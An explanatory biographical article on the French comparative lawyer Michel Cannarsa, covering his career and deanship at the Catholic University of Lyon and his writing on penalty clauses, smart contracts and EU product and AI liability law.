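# Michel Cannarsa: career and writings on contracts, product liability and artificial intelligence

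## Education, teaching posts and the deanship in Lyon

Michel Cannarsa is a French scholar of comparative private law who has run the Faculty of Law at the private Catholic University of Lyon (UCLy) since 2014. He writes mainly about contracts, product liability (a producer's duty to compensate people harmed by a defective product) and how new technology affects both. He has also co-edited several handbooks on smart contracts (computer code that carries out agreed terms automatically), legal technology, artificial intelligence and the metaverse.

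Private law is the law between persons and firms. If a kettle explodes and its owner sues the manufacturer, that is private law; a quarrel with the tax office is not. Comparative law is the study of how different legal systems handle the same problem, and the comparison that comes up most in Cannarsa's work is between two families of systems. Civil law systems, such as those of France and Italy, rest on codes, so a French judge with a broken contract on the desk starts from an article of the Civil Code. Common law systems, such as those of England and the United States, grew largely out of court decisions, and an English judge starts from what earlier judges decided in similar cases. (Confusingly, "civil law" can also mean everything that isn't criminal law. Here it means the family.)

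### Training in Lyon and Turin

Cannarsa left school in Lyon in 1994 with a baccalauréat in literature and languages, then studied law at Jean Moulin University Lyon 3, a public university. He took the two-year diploma in 1996, the licence (the French bachelor's degree) in 1997, a fourth-year maîtrise in public law (the law governing the state) in 1998 and a DEA in European Community law in 1999. The DEA was then the usual entry to doctoral research. So he seems to have come to private law fairly late, through European law. These dates come from his undated *Curriculum vitae*, which stops around 2018.

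Cannarsa earned a joint doctorate from Lyon 3 and Turin, supervised by Olivier Moréteau and Silvia Ferreri. He defended his thesis in Lyon on 16 December 2003 and received the mention "très honorable" with the jury's congratulations. The thesis compares how legal systems deal with liability for defective products, and the Milan publisher Giuffrè published it as a 582-page book in 2005.

Several people from his thesis defence later worked with Cannarsa, and his link with Turin in particular continued. Moréteau wrote a chapter with him on the French rule that lets a buyer sue a producer directly. Gianmaria Ajani, who sat on the jury, co-edited a 2005 volume with a chapter by Cannarsa on consumer sales. Michele Graziadei, one of the two examiners who reported on the thesis, co-edited a 2022 book on civil codes for which Cannarsa wrote about French codification.

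Cannarsa obtained his habilitation, the French qualification above the doctorate for supervising doctoral research, seventeen years after defending his thesis. According to his UCLy staff profile, *Michel Cannarsa*, he received it in 2020 from CY Cergy Paris University for work on the convergence of national and European law in new technologies and the law of obligations, which covers contracts and the duty to repair harm. He supervised a thesis on digital crime at Savoie Mont Blanc University from 2021 to 2024.

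### Posts and courses

Cannarsa first taught in Italy, as a teaching and research assistant at the University of Eastern Piedmont from 1999 to 2002, while working on his thesis. He gave seminars there in comparative private law and comparative legal systems. He returned to Lyon 3 in 2003 on a two-year temporary teaching and research contract, then stayed until 2010 as an outside lecturer.

From September 2005 to December 2006 he worked outside the university, as a lawyer in the European and international department of the Conseil supérieur du notariat, the national council of French notaries. French notaries are public officers who draw up the deeds for house sales, marriage contracts and inheritances. The experience probably helped him between 2018 and 2020, when he coordinated Notaries Beyond Frontiers, a project under the European Commission's Justice Programme on the EU's rules for the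 property of married couples. From December 2007 he coordinated Lyon 3's LL.M. (a master's-level degree) in international and European law. He moved to UCLy in 2010.

Cannarsa's interest in comparative law is clearer from his courses than from his employers. At Lyon 3 he taught the major legal systems of the world, international sales law and an introduction to the private law of the EU's member states. At UCLy he taught Common Law to third-year students from 2013 to 2017 and Law of Contract for a diploma in common law from 2016 to 2018, as well as the French course on obligations. Between 2019 and 2022 he also taught *Introduzione al diritto* at Université Lumière Lyon 2, the city's other public university with a law faculty, which offers a diploma in Italian law. He describes himself as bilingual in Italian and uses English every day at work. UCLy lists him as able to teach in French, Italian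 and English.

### Running the faculty

Cannarsa gave an account of the deanship in October 2025, in UCLy's *Témoignage directeur*, one of a series of testimonies for the faculty's 150th anniversary. He says he joined in 2010 because the director at the time wanted to develop the international side, above all a master's in international business law. The course ran entirely in English and led to a double degree with Maynooth University in Ireland. Maynooth University's *Dr Michel Cannarsa*, a profile from his early years in the job, also lists him as academic director of that master's. He was head of the faculty four years after he arrived.

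Franck Violet, the director from 2007 to 2014, had wanted all this. In his *Témoignage directeur*, Violet (2025) describes a policy, ambitious for its time, of sending students and staff abroad and receiving others from abroad. He adds that the international expansion after he left was on a much larger scale. His account is generous to his successor, but Violet is now UCLy's vice-rector for international development, and he was writing for an anniversary series, where criticism is unlikely.

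Cannarsa says that student and staff numbers grew strongly, which he attributes largely to new programmes, double degrees, teaching in English and the faculty's international turn, but he gives no figures. The faculty's magazine for 2021–2022 (UCLy, 2021) lists licences in Lyon and Annecy, a Europe and International track, two double degrees and a diploma in common law. UCLy's *Double diplôme* describes one of the double degrees, a three-year course with The City Law School in London that includes a year abroad and leads to a French licence and an English LL.B. The Annecy campus, which Cannarsa singles out as an especially happy venture, opened in 2020.

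Cannarsa is still dean, but his titles differ between French and English. The French version of UCLy's *Michel Cannarsa* lists him as *directeur* of the law faculty and *doyen* (dean) of the wider division for legal, political and social sciences, which he has headed since 2020. English pages mostly call him dean of both. The faculty itself has also changed. He signed the older *Dean's welcome* to students as director of the Law Faculty, and the newer *Message from the Dean* as Dean of the Faculty of Law and European and International Political Studies.

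One of Cannarsa's projects as dean was a law clinic on the future of technologies, a course in which students work on practical legal problems under supervision. In April 2017 he applied for research funding to try it out. That June he organised a round table on ethics, algorithms and justice with Lyon's administrative court of appeal, which hears appeals in disputes with public authorities, and in April 2018 he presented the clinic at a conference in Treviso as a joint project with that court. The clinic was also offered to students from elsewhere. The University of Lausanne lists Cannarsa as teaching a "Future of Digital Technologies Law Clinic and Moot Court" in Lyon.

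### A faculty that cannot award its own law degrees

Cannarsa likes to call his law faculty both an old lady and a young one, because it dates from 1875 but taught nothing between 1969 and 1996. Asked recently what the best present for it would be, he said the power to award degrees directly, which it lacks.

According to UCLy's *Our history*, the Catholic university opened Lyon's first law faculty on 25 November 1875, some months before the state opened its own. According to ICP, the Catholic institute in Paris, a law of 18 March 1880, championed by the republican minister Jules Ferry, barred private institutions from calling themselves universities and let only state faculties award national degrees. The Lyon faculty continued under these rules until the upheaval of May 1968. Pascale Boucaud, who directed the faculty after it reopened, writes in *Témoignage directrice* (2025) that the law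 students could not obtain their degrees in June 1969 and that the dismayed teachers suspended the programmes. Her account is second-hand, from Emma Gounot, who was teaching there at the time.

In 1995 the rector wanted to restore the faculty, and Boucaud had to find a public university in Lyon willing to sign an agreement. She approached Lyon 2, which agreed very quickly, and Lyon 3, which she says later regretted its slowness. Teaching resumed in September 1996 with only the first two years of the degree, which Cannarsa had just finished at Lyon 3.

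The need for a partner comes from statute. The Conseil d'État advises the French government on its bills and is also the highest administrative court. Its *Avis sur un projet de loi de modernisation et de régulation* (July 2025) explains that the education code gives the state a monopoly on conferring university degrees. Students at a private institution can obtain a national degree if their institution signs an agreement with a public university or asks the rector, the state's regional head of education, to set up an examining jury. A private institution can also issue its own diplomas, which the state can recognise. This is presumably why Cannarsa says that the faculty is only "sometimes" without the power it wants. The faculty cannot award the basic law degree, the licence, itself, and UCLy tells applicants that Lyon 2 awards it.

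Lyon 2's law faculty also votes on the Catholic University's (UCLy's) assessment rules and programmes. In October 2022 its council unanimously approved the rules for assessing students (Faculté de droit Julie-Victoire Daubié, 2022). The *Relevé des délibérations* (Faculté de droit Julie-Victoire Daubié, 2026) records the council's vote of 26 March 2026 on programmes for 2027 to 2031. The council renewed UCLy's existing tracks by 17 votes to 2 and accepted a new distance-learning licence by 18 to 1, but rejected a new master's, with 6 in favour, 7 against and 6 abstaining. Cannarsa had made his wish public five months earlier, and the rejection illustrates what he meant.

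According to the Conseil d'État, parliament can change the state's monopoly because it is an ordinary rule, not a constitutional one. A bill on private higher education passed its first reading in the Senate on 1 June 2026, but it would not give Cannarsa what he wants. The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à la régulation de l'enseignement supérieur privé* (2026) would keep an agreement with a public university as the main route to a national degree, open only to private institutions that hold a new state approval. If no public university agreed, the institution could ask the national evaluation council to assess the course. Depending on the result, the rector would then decide how to examine the students at non-profit institutions with the higher of two grades of approval, but could refuse to do this for other institutions. The bill went on to the National Assembly, where Anne Genetet, the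 deputy in charge of it, told News Tank's *Régulation du supérieur* that she intended to add to it.

Cannarsa thinks the faculty's future probably lies in European degrees. But the Conseil d'État points to a 2019 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that member states may, under certain conditions, require an institution to get authorisation before it confers university degrees.

### DiMatteo, Poncibò and the joint books

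Cannarsa has repeatedly co-edited books with Larry DiMatteo and Cristina Poncibò. DiMatteo holds a chair in contract law at the University of Florida, in both its business school and its law school, and is a former editor-in-chief of the *American Business Law Journal*. Poncibò is a legal scholar at the University of Turin, where Cannarsa did half of his doctorate. Before he and DiMatteo edited books together, Cannarsa wrote chapters for two volumes that DiMatteo edited with others, one on international sales law (2016) and one on Chinese contract law.

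The three of them organised a conference in Lyon on 4 and 5 May 2018 on smart contracts and blockchain, the shared ledger on which these contracts usually run. The conference led to two publications, which they edited: a special issue of the *European Review of Private Law* later that year and *The Cambridge Handbook of Smart Contracts, Blockchain Technology and Digital Platforms* (2019).

The next handbook, *The Cambridge Handbook of Lawyering in the Digital Age* (2021), collected work from a 2019 conference in the Netherlands on how technology is changing legal practice. Cannarsa and DiMatteo edited it with André Janssen and Pietro Ortolani of Radboud University, Francisco de Elizalde of IE University in Madrid and Mateja Durovic of King's College London. Poncibò rejoined Cannarsa and DiMatteo to edit *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). DiMatteo and Cannarsa then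 edited the *Research Handbook on the Metaverse and Law* (2024), following a 2023 conference on the subject in Lyon. A further handbook, on AI and regulation, edited by Cannarsa, Janssen, Letizia Coppo and Anne-Christine Fornage, is forthcoming from De Gruyter.

Janssen is also co-editor-in-chief of the *European Review of Private Law*. Cannarsa had been writing for the journal since at least 2013, when it published his review of an Italian book on asbestos liability, and he joined its editorial board in 2022.

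In the same year he became a member of the Council of the European Law Institute (ELI), an independent body in Vienna that studies European law and proposes reforms. He had already spoken on smart contracts at an ELI conference in Hull in March 2017, organised a seminar with the ELI on liability and digital technology in Lyon that November, and given a talk in February 2018 on independent expertise as a source of ideas for European law, using the ELI as his example. The ELI lists legal translation among his research fields, but his current UCLy profile no longer mentions it.

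## Contract law across legal systems and contracts written in code

Before Cannarsa wrote about contracts in code, he wrote about contractual penalties, the sums that parties fix in advance for breaking a contract. For example, a builder who promises a house by June might owe 1,000 euros for each week of delay. Penalties are a good subject for a comparative lawyer because French and English judges treat the same clause so differently. The third issue of the *European Review of Private Law* in 2015 opened with a group of articles on penalties, in which Cannarsa covered French law. In 2017 the journal published notes from eight legal systems on a new UK Supreme Court decision, and Cannarsa wrote the French one.

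### When a judge can change a penalty

Colaiuta, a lawyer in Paris, explains in the *International Construction Law Review* that under French law an agreed penalty has the force of law between the parties, and that a creditor can claim a penalty for mere delay on top of performance. So the buyer of the late house gets both the house and the money. But a French judge may reduce a manifestly excessive penalty or raise a derisory one, and the parties cannot contract out of this. According to the Max-EuP 2012 encyclopaedia entry *Penalty Clauses*, Roman law did not interfere with such clauses, and judges who can reduce them acquired the power fairly recently. The power takes into account that the person who agrees to a penalty often has the weaker bargaining position.

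English judges, by contrast, refuse to enforce a clause that punishes a breach, because damages are supposed to compensate. For a century they mainly asked whether the sum in the clause was a genuine estimate, made when the parties signed, of the loss a breach would probably cause. In November 2015 the Supreme Court replaced that test in two cases decided together, *Cavendish v Makdessi* and *ParkingEye v Beavis*. In *ParkingEye*, the court upheld an £85 charge for staying too long in a car park, although the charge wasn't an estimate of anyone's loss.

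English courts now assess a clause triggered by a breach of contract by the burden it places on the party in breach. According to Schelhaas (2017) in *Concluding Comparative Remarks in Relation to UK Supreme Court Cases*, the clause fails if that burden is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" that the other party has in performance. The test applies only to such clauses, not to terms that simply adjust the price.

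According to its abstract, Cannarsa's *French Case Note on the Penalty Clause Decisions* (2017) finds that the Supreme Court's decisions brought English law closer to French law in some ways but not in others. English judges now consider the substance of the clause and the creditor's legitimate interest, which is nearer to the French approach. But the Supreme Court made this change as part of a trend towards less intervention by judges, while French law, which parliament and government had reformed in 2016, was leaning towards more.

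Schelhaas, who wrote the closing comparison for the same issue, agrees that the gap has narrowed but lists the remaining differences. An English judge considers only the circumstances at signing, while nearly all the other judges in the comparison can also consider later events, including the actual loss. A clause that fails the English test fails completely, whereas judges elsewhere can reduce it. Her list is more useful to someone drafting a contract, but a comparison of tests can miss Cannarsa's point about direction, which is that two courts can apply similar tests while one is gaining power over contracts and the other is giving it up.

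Cannarsa states no preference between the two systems in the abstract of his note. In the abstract of *Behavioural Case for Contractual Penalties under the Common Law* (2015), his future co-editor DiMatteo, an American common lawyer, calls the civil law rule superior to the common law rule. The civil law rule enforces penalties unless they are manifestly excessive.

### Dry code and wet language

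Cannarsa returned to the question of how far a judge should be able to intervene in a contract when he wrote about smart contracts. His article *Interpretation of Contracts and Smart Contracts* (2018) appeared in the special issue that followed that year's Lyon conference.

Computer code is "dry" because it has one meaning and produces one result, while human language is "wet" because the same words can mean several things. An instruction to transfer 500 euros if a parcel hasn't arrived by 1 June is dry. A promise to deliver "within a reasonable time" is wet, and someone eventually has to decide what it means. Contracts in ordinary language therefore need interpretation, while code in theory doesn't need it and may leave no room for it.

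Cannarsa then compares how common law and civil law lawyers write contracts. Common law contracts are long and full of clauses of the form "if this happens, then that follows", which is close to how a programmer works. Lawyers write them this way partly to keep courts from interpreting the contract or interfering with it. Civil law contracts are generally shorter, because their drafters rely on general legal concepts outside the contract and know that a court will work out its "true meaning" if necessary. For example, a French drafter needn't spell out everything that good faith demands, because the Civil Code already requires good faith and judges know how to apply that requirement.

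A French lawyer who puts a contract into code therefore has to write more like an English one. This could change civil law practice considerably and bring the two traditions closer in both drafting and interpretation.

Cannarsa rightly qualifies his starting point ("if this assumption is accurate"). The convergence is also one-sided, since civil lawyers are making nearly all the changes. A bigger difficulty is that lawyers who draft alike can still face very different judges. A French judge can reduce a penalty however precisely the parties have worded it, because the power does not depend on unclear wording. Cannarsa's own note on penalties describes two systems whose rules came to look more alike while their judges' approaches diverged.

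### Less room for the courts

In *Contract Interpretation* (2019), a chapter in the *Cambridge Handbook of Smart Contracts, Blockchain Technology and Digital Platforms*, which he edited with DiMatteo and Poncibò, Cannarsa thinks it "quite likely" that smart contracts will reduce the courts' ability to intervene through interpretation, according to the publisher's summary. He doubts that a program can use relevant rules and events outside itself, which would limit its use for contracts that depend heavily on context. (The handbook's table of contents lists Cannarsa as the chapter's sole author, but the publisher's page for the chapter shows only the three editors.)

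He also says that courts must learn to interpret automated contracts, and that the contracts must let the parties control what happens in the real world and terminate if necessary, "during and after performance". The first demand differs slightly from the 2018 abstract because it implies that code leaves judges something to interpret. He returned to smart contracts in a 2025 chapter that discusses them together with NFTs, unique digital tokens on a blockchain.

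In the handbook's introduction, *Smart Contracts and Contract Law* (2019), DiMatteo, Cannarsa and Poncibò seem much more confident about the courts. They recall that blockchain grew out of a libertarian wish to do without banks, courts and other intermediaries, but they call the escape from law a "mere illusion".

Much of their case comes from an old debate about how to interpret contracts. Formalists want fixed rules and look for a contract's meaning only in the document. Contextualists also consider what the parties said in negotiations, their previous dealings and the customs of their trade. Smart contracts come close to the formalist ideal, but the three editors side with the contextualists. Formalists argue that strict reading would teach people to write clearer contracts. The editors answer that nobody can write a complete contract, even in code, because people can't foresee everything,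 one party usually knows things the other doesn't, and negotiating every possibility would cost too much.

They add that parties often leave terms vague on purpose. A twenty-year supply contract might oblige both firms to renegotiate if circumstances change, and the clause is useful because it doesn't fix the outcome. Their extreme case is the American cotton trade, which Lisa Bernstein studied. Dealers rely so heavily on their own customs and the threat of a bad reputation that their contracts mean little without them.

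So the editors expect code to work best where the law is already rigid, as with payments and transfers of title. They wrote that turning complex contracts into code "would be a disaster" with the technology of the time. That judgement is dated, because AI systems have since become very good at writing code, but better programming doesn't help when two firms have deliberately left a question open in their contract.

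This argument is also a problem for the 2018 article. If even long common law contracts full of "if" and "then" remain incomplete, their drafters haven't prevented courts from intervening either, and civil lawyers who copy the style shouldn't expect to.

According to DiMatteo and colleagues, courts will continue to read terms such as good faith into contracts, and to cancel or adjust contracts for duress, mistake or hardship. They will also consider context outside the code. Courts will often intervene after the code has run, so one party may have to "claw back" money from the other. The editors think such intervention is more likely in civil law countries, because the common law has no doctrine of hardship and England and Wales have no general duty of good faith.

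### An invented example: a machine 40 days late

In an invented example, not Cannarsa's, a firm sells a machine for 10,000 euros, and the parties put the sale into code. The code controls the buyer's 10,000 euros and a deposit of 20,000 euros from the seller. It gets the delivery date from the carrier's tracking system, which acts as an oracle, an outside source of data. For each day of delay, the code sends the buyer 500 euros from the deposit. The machine arrives 40 days late, so the buyer receives the full 20,000 euros. The delay cost the buyer only 2,000 euros, spent on renting a replacement at 50 euros a day.

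The code takes 40 × 500 = 20,000 euros from the deposit and releases the price to the seller. The seller has now handed over a machine and is 10,000 euros out of pocket. (The deposit is generous. DiMatteo and colleagues doubt that parties to long-term contracts will lock up money far in advance, and if the code had held only the price, it would have run out on day 20.)

A French court could decide that 20,000 euros is manifestly excessive, because it is twice the price and ten times the loss, and reduce it. The court doesn't have to reduce it, and if it does, it needn't go as low as the 2,000 euros lost. It might settle on 3,000 euros, for example.

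An English court has no such middle option. It asks whether 500 euros a day, with no upper limit, was out of all proportion to the buyer's legitimate interest when the parties signed. If the buyer had good reason to deter delay, for example because its factory would stand idle without the machine, the clause may be upheld, and the buyer then keeps the full sum even if the delay caused little loss. If the clause fails, it fails entirely, and the buyer can claim only ordinary damages.

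| Outcome | Buyer keeps | Seller gets back |
|---|---|---|
| The code runs and nobody sues | €20,000 | €0 |
| A French court reduces the penalty to €3,000 | €3,000 | €17,000 |
| An English court upholds the clause | €20,000 | €0 |
| An English court refuses to enforce the clause | €2,000 | €18,000 |

With a paper contract, the buyer would have had to ask for the 20,000 euros. The seller would have refused, the buyer would have sued, and a judge would have looked at the clause before any money moved. Here the money has already moved, so the seller has to sue. The buyer hasn't broken the contract, and the code did exactly what the parties had agreed. The only breach is the seller's, so the seller can only claim repayment. The editors foresee this too, and suggest that contract law may need new rules for performance that is technically correct but shouldn't stand.

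The seller can in principle get the same result as under a paper contract, but in practice it is worse off because it has to pay for the lawsuit and hope that the buyer is still solvent. If the buyer traded under a pseudonym, the seller first has to find out who the buyer is.

The result would differ again if a consumer owed the penalty under a trader's standard terms. Schelhaas points out that the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive then makes an unfair penalty invalid, even in countries where judges would normally reduce it. Cannarsa published an article on the enforcement of that directive in 2024.

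This example involves almost no interpretation, since everybody knows what "500 euros a day" means and the two courts differ only over whether the buyer may keep the money. That is why the 2019 chapter and the introduction mostly don't conflict. Cannarsa's chapter is about interpretation, which may well play a smaller role, while the introduction covers everything a court can do to a contract, most of which survives. Some tension remains, because the introduction, which Cannarsa also signed, states that courts will keep using trade customs to interpret smart contracts. But this looks like a difference of emphasis, especially as in his chapter he wants judges to get better at interpreting them.

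### Does code leave anything to interpret?

Scholars still disagree about the assumption behind the 2018 article. In *Interpretation and Smart Contracts*, Pavlova and Pavlov (2025) take a position close to Cannarsa's idea of "dry" code, arguing that a computer executes code and does not interpret it. In their view, ordinary rules leave room for human judgement when they are applied, but smart contracts remove it. The parties can no longer adapt to new circumstances, and judges can no longer correct a harsh result in the name of fairness.

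Pavlova and Pavlov also challenge James Grimmelmann, who argued in 2021 that smart contracts are much less certain than they look. They accept that people can be unsure what a program should do, what its users expect and what its consequences will be. But they say that none of this uncertainty is present when the code runs, and that the outcome is fixed at that moment. Freedom then moves from those who interpret rules to those who design them, and Pavlova and Pavlov worry about a new inequality between the "architects" of such systems and everyone else.

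A court, however, would look beyond that moment. If the programmer in the example had typed 5,000 instead of 500, the code would still have exactly one meaning, but it would be the wrong one. A judge would have to use the parties' emails or an earlier draft to find out what they had agreed, which is ordinary interpretation.

In *Demistificare gli smart contracts*, Janssen and Patti (2020) distinguish the code on the blockchain from the "smart legal contract", the actual agreement between the parties, which combines code with ordinary legal language. Cannarsa's description fits the code well but the agreement much less well.

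Their example of a wet term is compensation for delayed flights. EU rules give passengers fixed sums, and a smart contract could easily learn from an outside source of data that a plane was late. But the airline owes nothing if the cause was "extraordinary circumstances" that it couldn't have avoided with all reasonable measures, and a flight database can't show whether that was the case. Janssen and Patti, who take the point from another scholar, Guggenberger, conclude that vague terms like this cast doubt on the idea of a contract that performs itself entirely.

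Code can state clearly what must be paid but leave the legal nature of the payment uncertain. If the code moves 500 euros for a day's delay, the instruction would look the same whether the sum was a penalty for breach or part of a price that falls with time. A judge would have to look at what the parties were trying to do. The distinction matters a great deal in England, where the rule against penalties would apply only in the first case. Schelhaas notes that French law makes a similar distinction.

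On balance, Cannarsa's idea of "dry" code describes well how a program runs, but it is a poor guide to what a court would still have to do. *The Interpretation of Smart Contracts in the EU and the USA* concludes that traditional civil law principles will probably apply to agreements in code, although its abstract calls for a radical update of legislation.

### An off switch in EU law

EU law already has a rule much like Cannarsa's demand that parties be able to terminate a contract, though the rule may not last. Article 36 of the Data Act, a 2023 regulation on access to data, sets requirements for businesses that supply or deploy smart contracts for carrying out data-sharing agreements. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, these include strong access controls, an archive of transactions and code, and a mechanism for stopping the contract safely. The code must also be consistent with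 the underlying agreement, which suggests that the two can differ.

The rule resembles his demand, but there is no sign that his chapter influenced it. The rule is also much narrower than his demand, as it wouldn't cover the sale of the machine. If it had, someone could have stopped the payments on day 10, when 5,000 euros had been paid instead of 20,000. The claim for repayment would remain, because stopping the payments doesn't return money already paid.

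The European Commission now wants to delete Article 36 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that simplifies EU digital law. The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026) gives the Commission's reasons. The Commission finds terms such as "robustness" unclear, and it thinks that a safe way to stop a contract may be incompatible with public blockchains, whose records nobody can change. This objection also applies to Cannarsa's demand. The handbook's editors had raised the same problem when they asked how anyone would enforce an injunction against running code, and they left it to technologists to solve.

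Brando Benifei, who drafted the opinion, opposes the deletion. He accepts that the legal uncertainty needs attention but wants to keep minimum safeguards so that people can still control and audit these contracts. His text is only a draft, and his committee advises the two committees in charge.

The member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026), reported the next day that negotiations with Parliament were still to come. Parliament's own talks were paused because its largest group, the EPP, was split, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an undated notice from the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv. Article 36 therefore still appears to be in force as of early December 2026.

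## Product liability, AI ethics and AI regulation

Cannarsa's oldest subject is producers' liability to people injured by their products, on which he wrote his thesis. A 1985 European directive had set common rules on defective products, which France adopted only in 1998, ten years late. In April 2002, while Cannarsa was working on the thesis, the European Court of Justice ruled in *Commission des Communautés européennes contre République française* (2002) that France had adopted them incorrectly. France had, for example, made ordinary sellers liable on the same terms as producers. The court held that the treaty gave member states no right to depart from the directive, even in the victim's favour.

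Jean-Sébastien Borghetti's competing 756-page comparative study of product liability came out in 2004, a year before Cannarsa's book, according to Université Paris-Panthéon-Assas' *Liste des publications de Jean-Sébastien Borghetti* (2023).

### What an injured person has to prove

The 1985 directive imposes strict liability: the producer of a defective product has to pay even if it wasn't negligent, with a few exceptions, as the law firm McDermott Will & Emery explains in *Key Features of the New EU Product Liability Directive*. The injured person must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them. If a kettle explodes, for example, its owner has to show that their hand was burned, that the kettle was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the explosion caused the burn.

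A producer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably wasn't there when the product went on sale. In most countries it can also plead "development risk", meaning that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

These rules suit products such as kettles, which don't change after they leave the factory. In a hypothetical case, a phone app controls an insulin pump and learns from the wearer's blood sugar. The app orders too much insulin, and the wearer ends up in hospital. The damage is obvious, but the rest of the claim is hard to prove. The 1985 directive defined products as movable things, so it was doubtful whether an app counted as one. The app has also changed since the wearer installed it, through updates and its own learning, so its maker can argue that the fault came later. The wearer has no way of finding out why the app ordered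 that dose.

According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2023), such problems arise because digital products are intangible, complex, connected and dependent on data, and because AI can also act autonomously, keep adapting and be hard to predict or understand.

The old regime also had problems before AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, Bertolini (2025) points out that few people sued under the regime and even fewer won.

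### Cannarsa's turn to AI liability

For some years Cannarsa wrote about product liability mainly as a subject in international trade. He contributed chapters on it to both editions of a handbook on international sales law (2016 and 2021). He also wrote a European view of product liability in Asia (2022), which followed a talk in Hong Kong.

His first chapter on liability and technology, "Civil Liability and New Technologies" (2021), came out of a keynote at King's College London in February 2019. That November, an EU expert group, the New Technologies Formation, reported on the same subject. It found that safety rules can't prevent all harm from new technologies, and that victims typically rely on private law, especially tort, the law of compensation for wrongs outside contract.

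Cannarsa published two more chapters in 2023. "La responsabilité civile à l'épreuve de l'IA" appeared in a French book on AI and business law that he co-edited. "Liability Regimes and Consumer Protection" appeared in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, edited by Pellegrini and Ho-Dac, in the part on how consumers and authorities can enforce the law. That year he also examined a Bologna doctoral thesis on liability for connected devices in the home.

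Cannarsa's position is clearest in *AI, Consumers and Tort Law* (2024), a chapter subtitled "From Liability to Responsibility". According to the publisher's summary, he thinks AI developers' responsibilities are not clearly identified, and that governments will need to move from a "risk-based to a responsibility-based system". He suggests that an EU-wide fund, paid for by industry and insurance companies, could compensate for damage caused by AI and other digital technologies.

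A risk-based system, such as the EU's AI Act, sorts technologies by how dangerous they are and sets duties in advance. A responsibility-based system would presumably start from who has to answer for the harm. The fund is only "one possible approach", and nothing in the summary suggests that it would replace product liability.

A compensation fund would be familiar to a French lawyer, since France has had one for asbestos victims since the early 2000s. In 2006, Cannarsa wrote about compensation for catastrophes. Antunes, a law professor at the Catholic University of Portugal, argues more firmly for funds. He considers them necessary for injuries caused by high-risk AI because adjusting fault-based liability would not be enough.

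### The new directive and its missing companion

The EU has so far chosen to adapt its existing law. On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives, only one of which became law. In *Quelles responsabilités pour le recours à l'IA dans l'exploitation du robot ?*, Sénéchal describes the two proposals as a package aimed implicitly at AI.

The new Product Liability Directive was published in the EU's Official Journal on 18 November 2024 and repeals the old one from 9 December 2026, according to Rödl & Partner's *The New Product Liability Directive and Innovations in AI*. France and the other member states must write it into national law by the same date. The old rules will remain important for years because they will continue to cover products already on the market by then.

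The new directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A court can order the producer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The producer is also liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates or learning under its control. These rules would help the pump's wearer a good deal.

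Cannarsa is writing a chapter on the new directive with Geraint Howells of the University of Galway, for a volume on EU consumer legislation. In *AI and Consumers* (2024), the opening chapter of the handbook that contains Cannarsa's piece on tort law, Howells wants society to be reluctant to give up hard-won consumer rights for the sake of technology.

The other proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue under national fault-based rules by providing for disclosure of evidence and presumptions in the claimant's favour. It was also meant to cover harms that product liability misses, such as discrimination, as Agence Europe reported in *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*. In September 2024 Parliament's research service recommended widening the proposal to general-purpose AI, but the Commission withdrew it, as Inside Privacy notes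 in *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems* (2025). A job applicant rejected by a biased system therefore gets no help from either directive and has to rely on other law, such as anti-discrimination rules.

### A fund or a single operator?

Bertolini thinks neither directive was the right answer. In his view, the new Product Liability Directive improves procedure but still makes liability depend on a lack of safety. If the insulin app were as safe as anyone could reasonably expect but still ordered a dangerous dose once in ten million nights, a court might find no defect and award the wearer nothing.

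For high-risk AI, he would drop the requirements to prove fault and defect and hold one "operator" liable, the firm that controls the system and profits from it. The victim would then have one firm to sue. The operator would insure itself, include the cost in its price and recover money from other firms in the supply chain where appropriate. The idea goes back to a regulation that the European Parliament (2020) asked for.

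The European Law Institute's *Public Consultation on Civil Liability*, a response to the Commission, also considers strict liability, along with a comparison between AI and animals. The comparison is apt in France, where the owner of a dog that bites someone is liable without any fault. (Cannarsa sits on the institute's Council, but that doesn't make its response his.)

| Rule | What the wearer of the pump must show | Who pays |
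|---|---|---|
| 1985 directive | Damage, defect and causal link, if the app counts as a product | The producer |
| 2024 directive | The same, with help from disclosure and presumptions | The producer, including the app's maker |
| Bertolini's proposal | That the high-risk system caused the damage | The operator |
| An EU fund | Whatever the fund's rules require | Industry and insurers together |

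Cannarsa and Bertolini agree on more than the table shows. Bertolini complains that the AI Act's system of advance compliance has pushed civil liability from the centre of European AI policy. Cannarsa similarly calls for a move from risk to responsibility, but the two differ on who should pay.

A fund has the advantage when the responsible firm is bankrupt or cannot be identified. But it could give all firms less reason to be careful, because careful firms would pay for careless ones. Bertolini, however, finds no evidence that product liability ever made producers invest more in safety, and he credits safety regulation and reputation instead. If he is right, a fund would do little to make firms less careful, and it could still charge riskier firms more.

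Causation is a bigger problem. Asbestos funds work partly because some diseases, such as mesothelioma, have hardly any cause other than asbestos. A pump wearer's low blood sugar can have many causes, including a skipped meal. A fund, or a court applying Bertolini's rule, would still have to establish the cause, which is the part of the case that AI makes hardest.

Bertolini's plan also needs a clear definition of "high-risk" AI. The AI Act has one, but its drafters designed it to determine which systems need checks before sale. It is not obvious that the same definition should determine which victims get easier compensation.

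### Ethics guidelines while regulators waited

The EU began with ethics. Its High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission appointed, published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019, according to the draft of the European Parliament's 2020 resolution. The guidelines are soft law, meaning they guide conduct but are not legally binding.

The experts wrote that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, but they left the law largely aside. They started from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. From these they derived seven requirements:

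- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

A checklist helped developers turn the requirements into questions about their own systems. The maker of the insulin app, for example, would ask whether the wearer can override a dose and whether anyone could later work out why the app chose that dose. The checklist did not legally require firms to act on the answers.

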